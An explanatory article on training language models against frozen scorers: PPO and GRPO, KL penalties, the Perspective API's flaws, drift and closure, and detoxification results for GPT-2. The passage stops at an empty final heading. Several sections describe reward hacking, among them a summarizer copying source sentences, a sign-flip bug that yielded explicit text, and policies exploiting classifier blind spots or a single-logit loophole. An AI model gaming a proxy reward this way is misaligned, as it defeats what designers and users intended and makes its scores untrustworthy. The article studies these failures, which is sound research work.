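# Frozen toxicity classifiers and language-model judges as rewards for text generation

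## What does it mean to train a text generator against a frozen scorer?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have already written. It learns what text tends to look like, but this training alone does not make it more likely to produce polite text than abusive text, or a correct answer than a fluent wrong one. Reinforcement learning is one way to add such a preference. Developers score each text the model writes, then adjust the model to make high-scoring text more likely.

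People could supply the scores, but a training run needs far more than people can give. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of the method at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scored two million pieces of text per run but had at most 60,000 human judgements. So developers use a second model as the scorer. It may be a classifier that detects insults, a classifier that separates positive film reviews from negative ones, or another language model instructed to grade. The scorer is frozen if its weights (the learned numbers inside the network) stay the same throughout the run. The language model being trained is called the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever rule picks the next action.

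### One training step

Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* is a small worked example of the full setup. The policy is the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The scorer is a classifier that already separates positive from negative reviews on the film site IMDB. Each prompt is the first two to seven tokens of a real review, which GPT-2 continues for four to fifteen more tokens. The classifier then gives the prompt and continuation together a raw score for "positive". A sentence calling a movie really good gets about 2.6, and the same sentence with "bad" gets about −2.7. After every 256 continuations, the training algorithm slightly adjusts GPT-2's weights.

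About eighty batches of training, or two hours on one graphics processor, raised the mean score on a sample of sixteen prompts from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The sample is very small, and the only measure is the classifier that supplied the reward, so these figures show that training raised the score, but not whether a reader would find the new reviews more positive, or even readable.

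The update itself is simple at heart. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the field, writes its general shape as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation, $\theta$ the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability the policy assigns to $y$ given $x$. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good $y$ was. The weights move in that direction if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The score enters only as a multiplier, so the algorithm needs no access to the scorer's internals, and a commercial web service that returns a number is enough. For the same reason, the reward can reinforce only text that the policy produces.

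A single score for a whole text gives a generator little guidance. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes writing as a sequence of decisions in which each token is an action, chosen from about 32,000 options in the LLaMA models. The score usually comes only after the last token. Raw scores are also noisy, so algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, and call the difference the advantage. A suitable baseline makes updates much less erratic without changing their average direction. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms that matter most here, differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

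Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network alongside the policy to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It typically makes several small updates from each batch, so after the first update the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the texts. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the text was sampled. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that moving further in the rewarded direction no longer improves the training objective. With a band of 0.2 on either side, the setting in the film-review example, a token that had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage gets no further push from that batch once it passes 12%. The limit applies to each batch separately, so the policy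 can still change a lot over the roughly two thousand batches of a run like Ziegler and colleagues'.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the additional network, which is often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, sampled 64 answers to each question and used their mean score as the baseline. Training makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the spread of scores in the group, and every token in the answer shares that advantage. Only score differences within a group affect the advantage. If a scorer gives every answer to a question an extra half point, the error cancels out, but if it gives the extra half point only to answers that open with a compliment, the policy learns to open with compliments. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025)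 points out that when all answers in a group succeed or all fail, the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward.

### The score as a stand-in, and the charge for drifting

The score is a proxy reward for what designers usually want, such as text that people find inoffensive or answers that are right. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it stands for, or while lowering that quality. The term does not imply intent on the policy's part. Training updates the policy to raise the score, so if an easily produced feature of the text raises the score, training reinforces that feature.

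Ziegler and colleagues got a borderline case of reward hacking when they trained GPT-2 to summarize. They had told their human labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers disagreed. In OpenAI's companion post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they attributed the labelers' choices to wanting to work fast, because a summary with copied sentences is quick to pick. Training had succeeded by the labelers' standard but had gone partly wrong by the designers', although the copied summaries were accurate. Calling a result reward hacking therefore makes sense only once someone has said which quality the score was meant to track.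 The team also collected fresh labels and retrained its scorer throughout the run, but this did not help because the fault lay in the labels.

The standard safeguard is a charge for moving away from the starting model. Developers keep an unchanged copy of the policy from before training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

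where $D$ is the set of prompts, $r(x,y)$ the frozen scorer's verdict and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developers choose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over texts that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the starting model would seldom have produced. The whole second term is the KL penalty.

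Suppose training makes a continuation a hundred times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the objective subtracts 0.46 from the continuation's reward. Drifting this far to exploit a trick is worthwhile only if the trick raises the score by more than 0.46. The best policy under this objective is the starting model's distribution tilted towards high scores, with $\beta$ controlling how strong the tilt is.

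Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and within the range where the scorer's ratings are meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty was also needed to keep passages coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid. The coefficient $\beta$ was hard to set because runs with the same value but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, the team instead fixed a target distance and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ during training.

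A coding error showed the researchers that the penalty kept text readable but did nothing to make it acceptable. A software change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy was trained toward the lowest possible score while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and while the researchers slept, the policy learned to write only that, fluently, whatever the prompt.

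PPO conventionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and that many such runs omit them.

### Where the score comes from

A classifier built for another purpose is the easiest scorer to obtain because it already exists. Ziegler and colleagues trained a network to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, then used its output to reward continuations of passages from novels. They compared the resulting policy with one whose scorer had learned from 5,000 human choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation. Labelers preferred the policy trained with the second scorer in 77% of contexts. Some of that gap is expected, because these labelers came from the same workforce that had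 supplied the 5,000 choices. But praise for a product also differs from cheerfulness in a story, so a classifier trained to detect the first measures the second only roughly.

A judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it how to grade. Lambert reproduces a well-known example from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to avoid being swayed by their order or length, and to give a verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format. Because the prompt sets the criterion and the judge needs no further training, developers can change what they reward by editing the text, which they can't do with a toxicity classifier. However, the verdict depends on how the model applies the instructions.

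A reward model in the narrow sense is a scorer that developers fit to human preferences for the task at hand. Labelers pick the best of several responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to score the chosen response higher than the others. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, uses this kind of scorer, which serves here mainly as a comparison. According to Lambert, prompted judges tend to trail such models on reward-model benchmarks. But Chaudhari and colleagues stress that reward models trained on limited feedback assign inaccurate values to inputs unlike those in their training data. A reward model can be frozen too, and then it shares the weakness of the other scorers.

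### Why developers freeze the scorer

The first reason to keep the scorer frozen is cost. Updating it requires collecting new judgements on the text the generator has started to produce, and a ready-made classifier or language-model judge is appealing because it requires none.

One reason to freeze the scorer is stability, as Ziegler and colleagues learned from experience. Their system gathered labels, retrained the scorer and trained the policy all at once. A bug in any part could break the whole run, and it was hard to debug one part while the others kept changing. OpenAI reported that labels had to come back within about half an hour of the text being generated, and that declines in their quality often went unnoticed until training was over. The team recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training the scorer, freezing it while the policy trains, and then repeating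 the process with labels on the new policy's output. This freezes the scorer for one round at a time, whereas an off-the-shelf classifier usually stays frozen permanently.

A fixed scorer also keeps measurements comparable. If the scorer changes during a run, a rising average may come from the policy or from the scorer, and nobody can tell which without further tests. When Ziegler and colleagues asked human labelers for ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version of their work, the ratings drifted over training as the labelers got used to the changing texts. A frozen classifier gives a text the same score throughout training, but a language-model judge does so only approximately unless its developers remove the randomness from its sampling.

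How much freezing the scorer hurts seems to depend on the task. For continuing stories in a given style, labelers saw no real difference between a policy trained with a frozen scorer and one whose scorer kept getting fresh labels. For summaries, they preferred the policy with fresh labels on roughly two thirds of the articles. *DeepSeekMath* raises the general concern that as the policy changes, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it. Its remedy was to retrain the reward model on the policy's recent output, with a tenth of the older data mixed in.

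Without such retraining, the scorer's errors stay fixed while the policy trains. Suppose a classifier overrates one stock phrase. Once the policy produces the phrase by chance, the update makes it slightly more likely, so it appears more often and gets the same inflated score each time. A person who read the output could mark the phrase down, and a scorer retrained on that mark would stop overrating it, but a frozen scorer keeps giving it the same score throughout training. A KL penalty, if there is one, can restrain the policy, or someone who looks at the samples can stop the run.

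In animals, innate detectors built largely by the genome are thought to respond to simple cues and trigger rewards, while other parts of the brain learn from scratch how to obtain those rewards. A frozen scorer plays a similar role for a text generator. In both cases, a fairly crude, fixed signal steers a learner that keeps changing, and the learner may find ways to trigger the signal when the thing it stands for is absent.

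## What do toxicity and sentiment classifiers measure, and how fixed are they?

Researchers who need a ready-made toxicity score have mostly used the Perspective API, a free web service. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help publishers moderate online comments, not to provide rewards for language models. For each piece of text, it returns separate scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, but most research uses only the toxicity score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the service's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

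### From a definition to a score

Under Jigsaw's public definition, a comment is toxic if it is impolite or unreasonable and is also likely to make others leave the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for the annotators who labeled the training data accepted either condition alone. A blunt comment that nobody would leave over can therefore be labeled toxic in the training data without meeting the published definition. The link between toxicity and people leaving is also doubtful, since Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

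The classifier was trained on the labels, not the definition. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) describes the version then in use as a convolutional neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It reports an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, explained on its website that the model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic, which describes the measurement better than the official definition does.

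People disagree a lot about which comments are toxic. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave five experienced annotators Jigsaw's definition and the same 1,000 tweets. One annotator found 12 toxic tweets and another found 103. A classifier fitted to such labels learns something like the average opinion of its annotators, and Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

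The service also runs on more than one network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer model that Jigsaw launched in December 2021 for ten additional languages. It reads raw bytes instead of words from a fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle disguised spellings such as "@" for "a". Jigsaw first trained it on a mix of web text and a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then on 38 million labeled records, heavily weighted towards English. Languages that the service already covered kept their old models at first, so a researcher who compared toxicity scores in Arabic and English in early 2022 was comparing the outputs of two different networks.

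### Scoring a text in isolation

The service scores each text without information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is a joke between friends or a threat to a stranger. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the classifier therefore wrongly flags people who argue against hate speech or use a slur for their own group, and it misses hostility that readers need background knowledge to recognize.

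They also report, drawing on earlier work by Talas and Hutchings, that the service read only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. The limit may come from the size of the network's input, since Lees and colleagues' model takes at most 512 bytes. If a policy generates a longer text, anything after the first 501 characters has no effect on its reward.

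Text from a language model is further from the classifier's training data than an ordinary web page is. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, three of the researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 passages by GPT-2. Their ratings correlated with the API's scores at 0.83 for the web documents but only 0.65 for GPT-2. Both samples were small, and GPT-2 had not yet been trained against the score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) identified truncation as one source of error. Researchers often stop generation after 20 tokens, which can cut a word in half and leave "ass" at the end of a harmless sentence, triggering the classifier.

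### False alarms on identity terms and dialect

Some of the classifier's errors affect particular groups of people. In a slide presentation, Jigsaw showed how a naively trained toxicity model scores harmless sentences that name such groups. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, above Jigsaw's recommended cut-off of 0.8. A one-line definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. People online often attack some groups, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in toxic training comments, and the model learns to treat the names as evidence of toxicity.

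To fix this, Jigsaw added several thousand harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to a training set of about 128,000 comments, so that the model would also see the names in neutral contexts. This works only for the terms and languages that someone thinks to check. Lees and colleagues tested their newer model on a mix of toxic sentences without an identity term and harmless sentences with one. For some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the AUC was 0.5 or lower, so the model separated the two kinds of sentence no better than chance.

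Classifiers make similar errors with dialect. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that toxicity detectors overestimate toxicity in African-American English, and Hartmann and colleagues list the dialect among the content that the Perspective API flags disproportionately. A plausible explanation is that the classifiers rely heavily on individual words, including swearwords and slurs that mean something different to the people who use them. The same reliance makes them miss abuse in words they recognize less reliably. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't trace their cause, because Jigsaw published so little about its annotators and their work.

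When a toxicity classifier wrongly flags a sentence about a gay film festival, a moderator can overrule it. If the classifier's score is used as a reward, the training algorithm cannot correct the error, so it discourages the sentence much as it discourages an insult.

### Is the score a probability?

Jigsaw told developers to read the score as a probability, so that 0.8 means eight readers in ten would find the comment toxic. Welbl and colleagues accept this and call the scores calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. They add that a higher score indicates greater certainty that a text is toxic, not more severe toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues reject the claim that the scores are calibrated, and say that they do not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators.

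Much of the dispute turns on which texts the calibration refers to. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Scores can be perfectly calibrated on such a dataset and far too high on ordinary text, where toxicity is rarer. Let $s$ be the score and $q$ the share of toxic texts in the new material. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability $p$:

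$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When one text in ten is toxic, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 0.50 probability that the text is toxic, a score of 0.7 to 0.21, and a score of 0.5 to 0.10.

Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective on tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 British general election. They drew 1,000 tweets spread evenly across the range of scores and labelled each by majority vote of five annotators. A tweet with a score of 0.7 had a probability of about 0.2 of being labelled toxic. The close agreement with the calculation above is partly luck, since nobody knows the true share of toxic tweets, and these annotators may have been more tolerant than Jigsaw's. But the gap between score and probability is large, and all five annotators found toxicity less often than the scores implied. The scores were much better at ranking the tweets, with an AUC of 0.90.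 When the researchers recalibrated the scores on 80% of the tweets, the mean squared error of the probabilities on the other 20% fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore right, at least for these tweets, that the raw score is not a probability.

A moderator who removes every text scoring above a threshold only needs the classifier to rank texts correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores, because it maximizes average reward. If one text in ten is toxic, lowering a text's score from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the chance that it is toxic by 29 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 cuts the chance by only 11. A reward equal to the negative of the score rises by 0.2 in both cases.

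### How a hosted scorer changes

The clearest evidence that the service changed over time comes from the dataset that made it a standard tool for testing language models. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is a prompt for a language model to continue, and the API scores the continuation. For each of the $N$ prompts, the model writes 25 continuations $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{i25}$ of up to 20 tokens. With $s$ as the toxicity score, the two metrics are

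$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, s(y_{ij})$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j}\, s(y_{ij}) \ge 0.5\Big]$$

Expected maximum toxicity averages the worst score for each prompt, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation. On prompts that were not themselves toxic, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce the second figure, so it does not mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic. Both metrics depend on a few high scores, which makes them sensitive to false alarms and to changes in the classifier.

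In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) sent the same prompts to the API again in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still did.

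Many of the changes were plainly improvements. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, had scored 0.87 in 2020 and now scored 0.01. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while a remark about "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. Jigsaw had evidently retrained the model, as a company that serves moderators should, but it didn't number the versions or offer access to old ones. It ran a mailing group for announcements, where it warned that scores might change without an announcement.

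The API's scores could shift within months. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, was about half a year old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models. On the benchmark's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that the API calls toxic, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published in late 2022, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, and the researchers found no announcement that explained the change. Anyone who trained a policy that year and compared its new scores with a rival's published ones would have mistaken part of the classifier's drift for an effect of training.

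A hosted scorer will usually behave like a frozen one during a training run of a few hours. But the researcher cannot confirm this, and a second run months later may use a different reward.

### The closure and what survives it

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied this service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. When the same classifier filters a model's training text and then grades its output, the evaluation can't detect what the filter wrongly removed.

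Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The company cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. To prepare for the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million snippets. Each record has six scores and the time of the query, which stands in for the missing version number. The release does not include the texts, so users must get them from the original datasets.

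After the shutdown, researchers will still be able to use the 2026 models' scores for those texts to recompute statistics and to compare a new classifier with the old service. They can also use the 2020 scores that Gehman and colleagues published with their prompts. But they will not be able to score new text, so they cannot test a new language model by the original protocol. They also cannot repeat any training run that used the API as its reward, because a policy in training writes texts that no archive contains.

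A downloadable classifier avoids this problem because its weights stay the same for as long as someone keeps the file. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone. Hosted alternatives can still change. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a "latest" label and may change the model behind it.

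### Sentiment classifiers and the scale of the reward

The sentiment classifiers that researchers use as rewards are mostly downloadable. Hugging Face's film-review example uses DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, which is a network built to analyze text rather than generate it. The classifier was trained on IMDB reviews labeled positive or negative, so it measures how closely a text resembles a favorable film review. SiEBERT is a larger network trained on reviews, tweets and other English text, so it is less tied to one kind of writing. Both sort texts into two classes, so a higher score indicates greater certainty that a text is positive, not necessarily stronger praise. They also return a score for any input, including a shopping list or an empty text.

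DistilBERT produces two raw numbers, called logits, one for each class. With $z_+$ for positive and $z_-$ for negative, the probability that the text is positive is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_+ - z_-)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_+ - z_-$$

For "this movie was really good!!", the two logits are 2.56 and −2.29, and $p$ is 0.992. With "bad" in place of "good", they are −2.73 and 2.34, and $p$ is 0.006. A developer can use either $p$ or a logit as the reward. Both rank texts in the same order if the logit is the difference $z_+ - z_-$ (the log-odds), but the same improvement in a text can raise the two rewards by very different amounts.

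Raising a text's score from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.49 in probability and 4.6 in log-odds (the logit). Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 in probability, about a fiftieth as much, but 2.3 in log-odds, half as much. A policy trained on probabilities therefore has little left to gain once its texts are clearly positive, and even a mild KL penalty will hold it there. Logits have no upper limit, so a policy trained on them continues to gain reward from raising the score.

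Hugging Face uses only the positive logit as the reward. Since the two logits nearly mirror each other in its examples, this reward rises roughly half as fast as the difference between them, but it doesn't level off either. After training, the median reward was about the same as for the "really good" sentence, so a probability reward would already have been close to its maximum. Using one logit also creates a loophole, because text that raises both logits equally earns a higher reward without changing the classifier's predicted probabilities.

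The choice of algorithm also matters, because GRPO rescales rewards by their spread within a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers score between 0.990 and 0.999, rescaling makes their differences as large as if the scores ran from 0.1 to 0.9. A probability reward then loses most of its flattening near 1, and the policy keeps moving unless there is a KL penalty.

Logits still distinguish a very poor attempt from a slightly better one early in training, when nearly every text may score close to zero. They also remove the base-rate problem from the calibration dispute, because correcting for the true share of toxic texts adds the same constant to every log-odds score, and the baseline in the training algorithm subtracts it again. But checking whether a score of 0.999 means one error in a thousand would require thousands of annotated texts at that level, and Vidgen and colleagues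 had 1,000 for the whole scale. Training on logits therefore keeps rewarding differences at the extremes that nobody has compared with readers' opinions.

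## Does training against a toxicity classifier make text less toxic to people?

Training against a toxicity classifier probably makes text less toxic to people, but the improvement they notice seems much smaller than the drop in the classifier's scores. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups trained GPT-2 against toxicity classifiers and reported large reductions in automatic toxicity scores. Only one of the four experiments described here had people compare the trained model's text with the original model's. The most detailed human evidence comes from Welbl and colleagues, who filtered training data and steered generation instead of using reinforcement learning. They also found side effects that the later experiments barely measured.

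### Four ways to turn a toxicity score into a reward

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses the Perspective API's score as the reward. GPT-2 large continues 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the API scores the continuations. The algorithm sorts them by score into five groups of equal size and puts a special token in front of each text to mark its group. The model then learns to predict each text from its prompt and token, with a KL penalty. To collect new texts, the researchers give the model the least toxic group's token, so the pool improves from round to round. They use the same token at test time.

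The toxic examples help by teaching the policy what the tokens mean. Training on the best group alone reduced toxicity further, but it also lowered the share of distinct two-token sequences in the output from 0.79 to 0.43.

That share, the number of different sequences divided by the length of the text, is a common measure of diversity. Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a larger language model, here GPT-2 XL, predicts the text well. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so they report the two measures together.

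On 10,000 harmless test prompts, Quark cut the toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25) from 0.520 to 0.035, while perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. PPO with the same reward reached 0.044, with a perplexity of 14.3. DExperts, an earlier method that adjusts the model's word choices during generation, reached 0.128, with a perplexity of 32.4. Reinforcement learning was thus an advance at the time, since earlier methods had made text clumsier when they reduced its toxicity.

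Part of the apparent drop in toxicity from GPT-2 to Quark may be due to drift in the API, because Lu and colleagues took GPT-2's scores from a paper published in 2021 but queried the API for Quark between January and May 2022. The comparison with PPO is safer because they ran PPO themselves.

Quark gives each continuation a single score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead queried the API after every sentence and trained GPT-2 large with PPO. If $s$ is the toxicity score and $y_1, \dots, y_j$ are the sentences so far, sentence $j$ earns

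$$r_j = s(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - s(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Each sentence therefore earns the drop in toxicity that it causes, and it pays for any rise. Suppose that a continuation has three sentences and that an empty text scores 0. The first sentence is harmless, and the text scores 0.05. The second is an insult, which brings the score to 0.60. The third is harmless again and dilutes the insult, so the whole text scores 0.45. The rewards are

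$$0-0.05=-0.05,\qquad 0.05-0.60=-0.55,\qquad 0.60-0.45=+0.15$$

The rewards add up to −0.45, the change in toxicity over the whole text with its sign reversed. The sum always equals this value because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The third sentence earns a reward just for following an insult, but the policy can't gain by insulting first and diluting the toxicity afterwards. It would have earned more by stopping after the first sentence.

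The usual reward for the whole text is $1-s(y)$, or 0.55 in this example. It differs from the sum of the sentence rewards by 1 for every text, so both rewards rank texts in the same order unless the algorithm discounts later rewards. Sentence rewards apply the penalty at the end of the insult, whereas with a single score at the end of the text, PPO needs many texts to learn which sentence lowered the reward.

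In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the whole-text reward lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and the sentence reward lowered it to 0.081. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence reward. Perplexity was 11.75 with the whole-text reward and 9.77 with the sentence reward, close to GPT-2's 9.58. These are averages over three runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area. The sentence reward requires one query per sentence, but texts were limited to 48 tokens, so there can't have been many sentences in each.

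Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, reward each token separately with a method called TOLE. A classifier estimates the probability that the text so far is harmless, before and after each token, and the token's reward depends on the change. TOLE passes this change through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, so a token that changes nothing earns 0.5. Unlike Wu and colleagues' rewards, TOLE's therefore don't add up to the change over the whole text.

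TOLE also sorts the rewards into a few ranges and adds random noise within each range to keep the policy from fitting the classifier's quirks. The policy can still learn that one token was much better than another, but it gets little information from small differences. When Li and colleagues removed this step in a sentiment task, both accuracy and diversity declined during training. They also checked whether a classifier trained on complete texts can score unfinished sentences. On sentiment, it produced almost the same results as a classifier trained on fragments.

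Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO, using a reward classifier designed to raise fewer false alarms on text about identity groups. On toxic prompts, their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, cut the toxicity probability from 0.700 to 0.040.

The table below gives each method's figures before and after training. For Reinforce-Detoxify, the toxicity figures are for harmless prompts, and the perplexities are ranges across prompts about different social groups. Diversity is the share of three-token sequences that are distinct.

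| Method | Source of the reward | Texts per prompt | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | Perspective API | 25 | 0.527 → 0.196 | 0.520 → 0.035 | 11.3 → 12.5 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | own classifier | 20 | 0.357 → 0.118 | 0.234 → 0.005 | 71–84 → 74–95 | not given |
| Sentence-level reward | Perspective API | 4 | 0.192 → 0.081 | not given | 9.6 → 9.8 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
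| TOLE | own classifier | 25 | 0.527 → 0.206 | 0.520 → 0.105 | 11.3 → 15.5 | 0.85 → 0.80 |

Within each row, toxicity falls by more than half while the text stays about as fluent and nearly as varied as before. The rows are not comparable, because the most toxic of 25 texts tends to be more toxic than the most toxic of 4, the models differ in size, and the API changed over these years.

All four groups trained an old model that continues text rather than following instructions and graded it with a service that is about to close. Their measurements are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems in interpreting them apply to any frozen classifier.

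### Rare outputs behind a good average

If every continuation carries the same risk, Quark's toxicity probability of 0.035 over 25 continuations means about one continuation in 700 is toxic, compared with one in 34 for GPT-2. Even at this much lower rate, a service that produced a million such continuations a day would produce about 1,400 that the API classifies as toxic.

Training does little to remove the remaining toxic outputs, because reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. Suppose the policy writes a vicious threat, scored at 0.9 for toxicity, once in 10,000 texts. Eliminating the threat would raise the average reward by less than 0.0001, and the algorithm can penalize it only once in 10,000 samples. The benchmark would usually miss it too, since a set of 25 continuations would contain such a threat only 0.25% of the time.

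How often a model produces toxic text also depends on the prompt. After Faal and colleagues' training, toxic prompts were eight times as likely as harmless ones to produce at least one toxic continuation. An average over harmless prompts is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to a user who is trying to provoke it. To remove the worst outputs, developers have to search for them, by writing provocative prompts or sampling low-scoring text, and then train the model against what they find.

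### Training and grading with the same classifier

Lu et al. and Wu et al. used the Perspective API both as the reward and as the measure of success, which makes the evaluation circular. A policy can lower the API's score by writing less toxic text, by avoiding harmless text that the API scores as too toxic, or by writing hostile text that the API fails to recognize. Good perplexity and diversity figures rule out gibberish, but fluent and varied text can still be insulting in ways that the API misses.

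Faal and colleagues and Li and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by training their own reward classifiers and using the API only for grading. But Faal and colleagues trained theirs on comments published by Jigsaw, and Li and colleagues used comments from a Kaggle contest that was apparently also run by Jigsaw. If the annotators of those comments shared a blind spot with the annotators behind the API, the reward and the grade are wrong in the same places, and grading with a separate classifier doesn't reveal those errors.

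Two sets of results may show how much circularity can matter, though they are weak evidence. Li and colleagues reran Quark and PPO for comparison and got toxicity probabilities of 0.118 and 0.130, about three times the 0.035 and 0.044 that Lu and colleagues had reported. One would expect this gap if the reruns used Li and colleagues' classifier as the reward instead of the API. However, Li and colleagues don't say which reward they used, and the API may also have changed in between.

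### What human raters found

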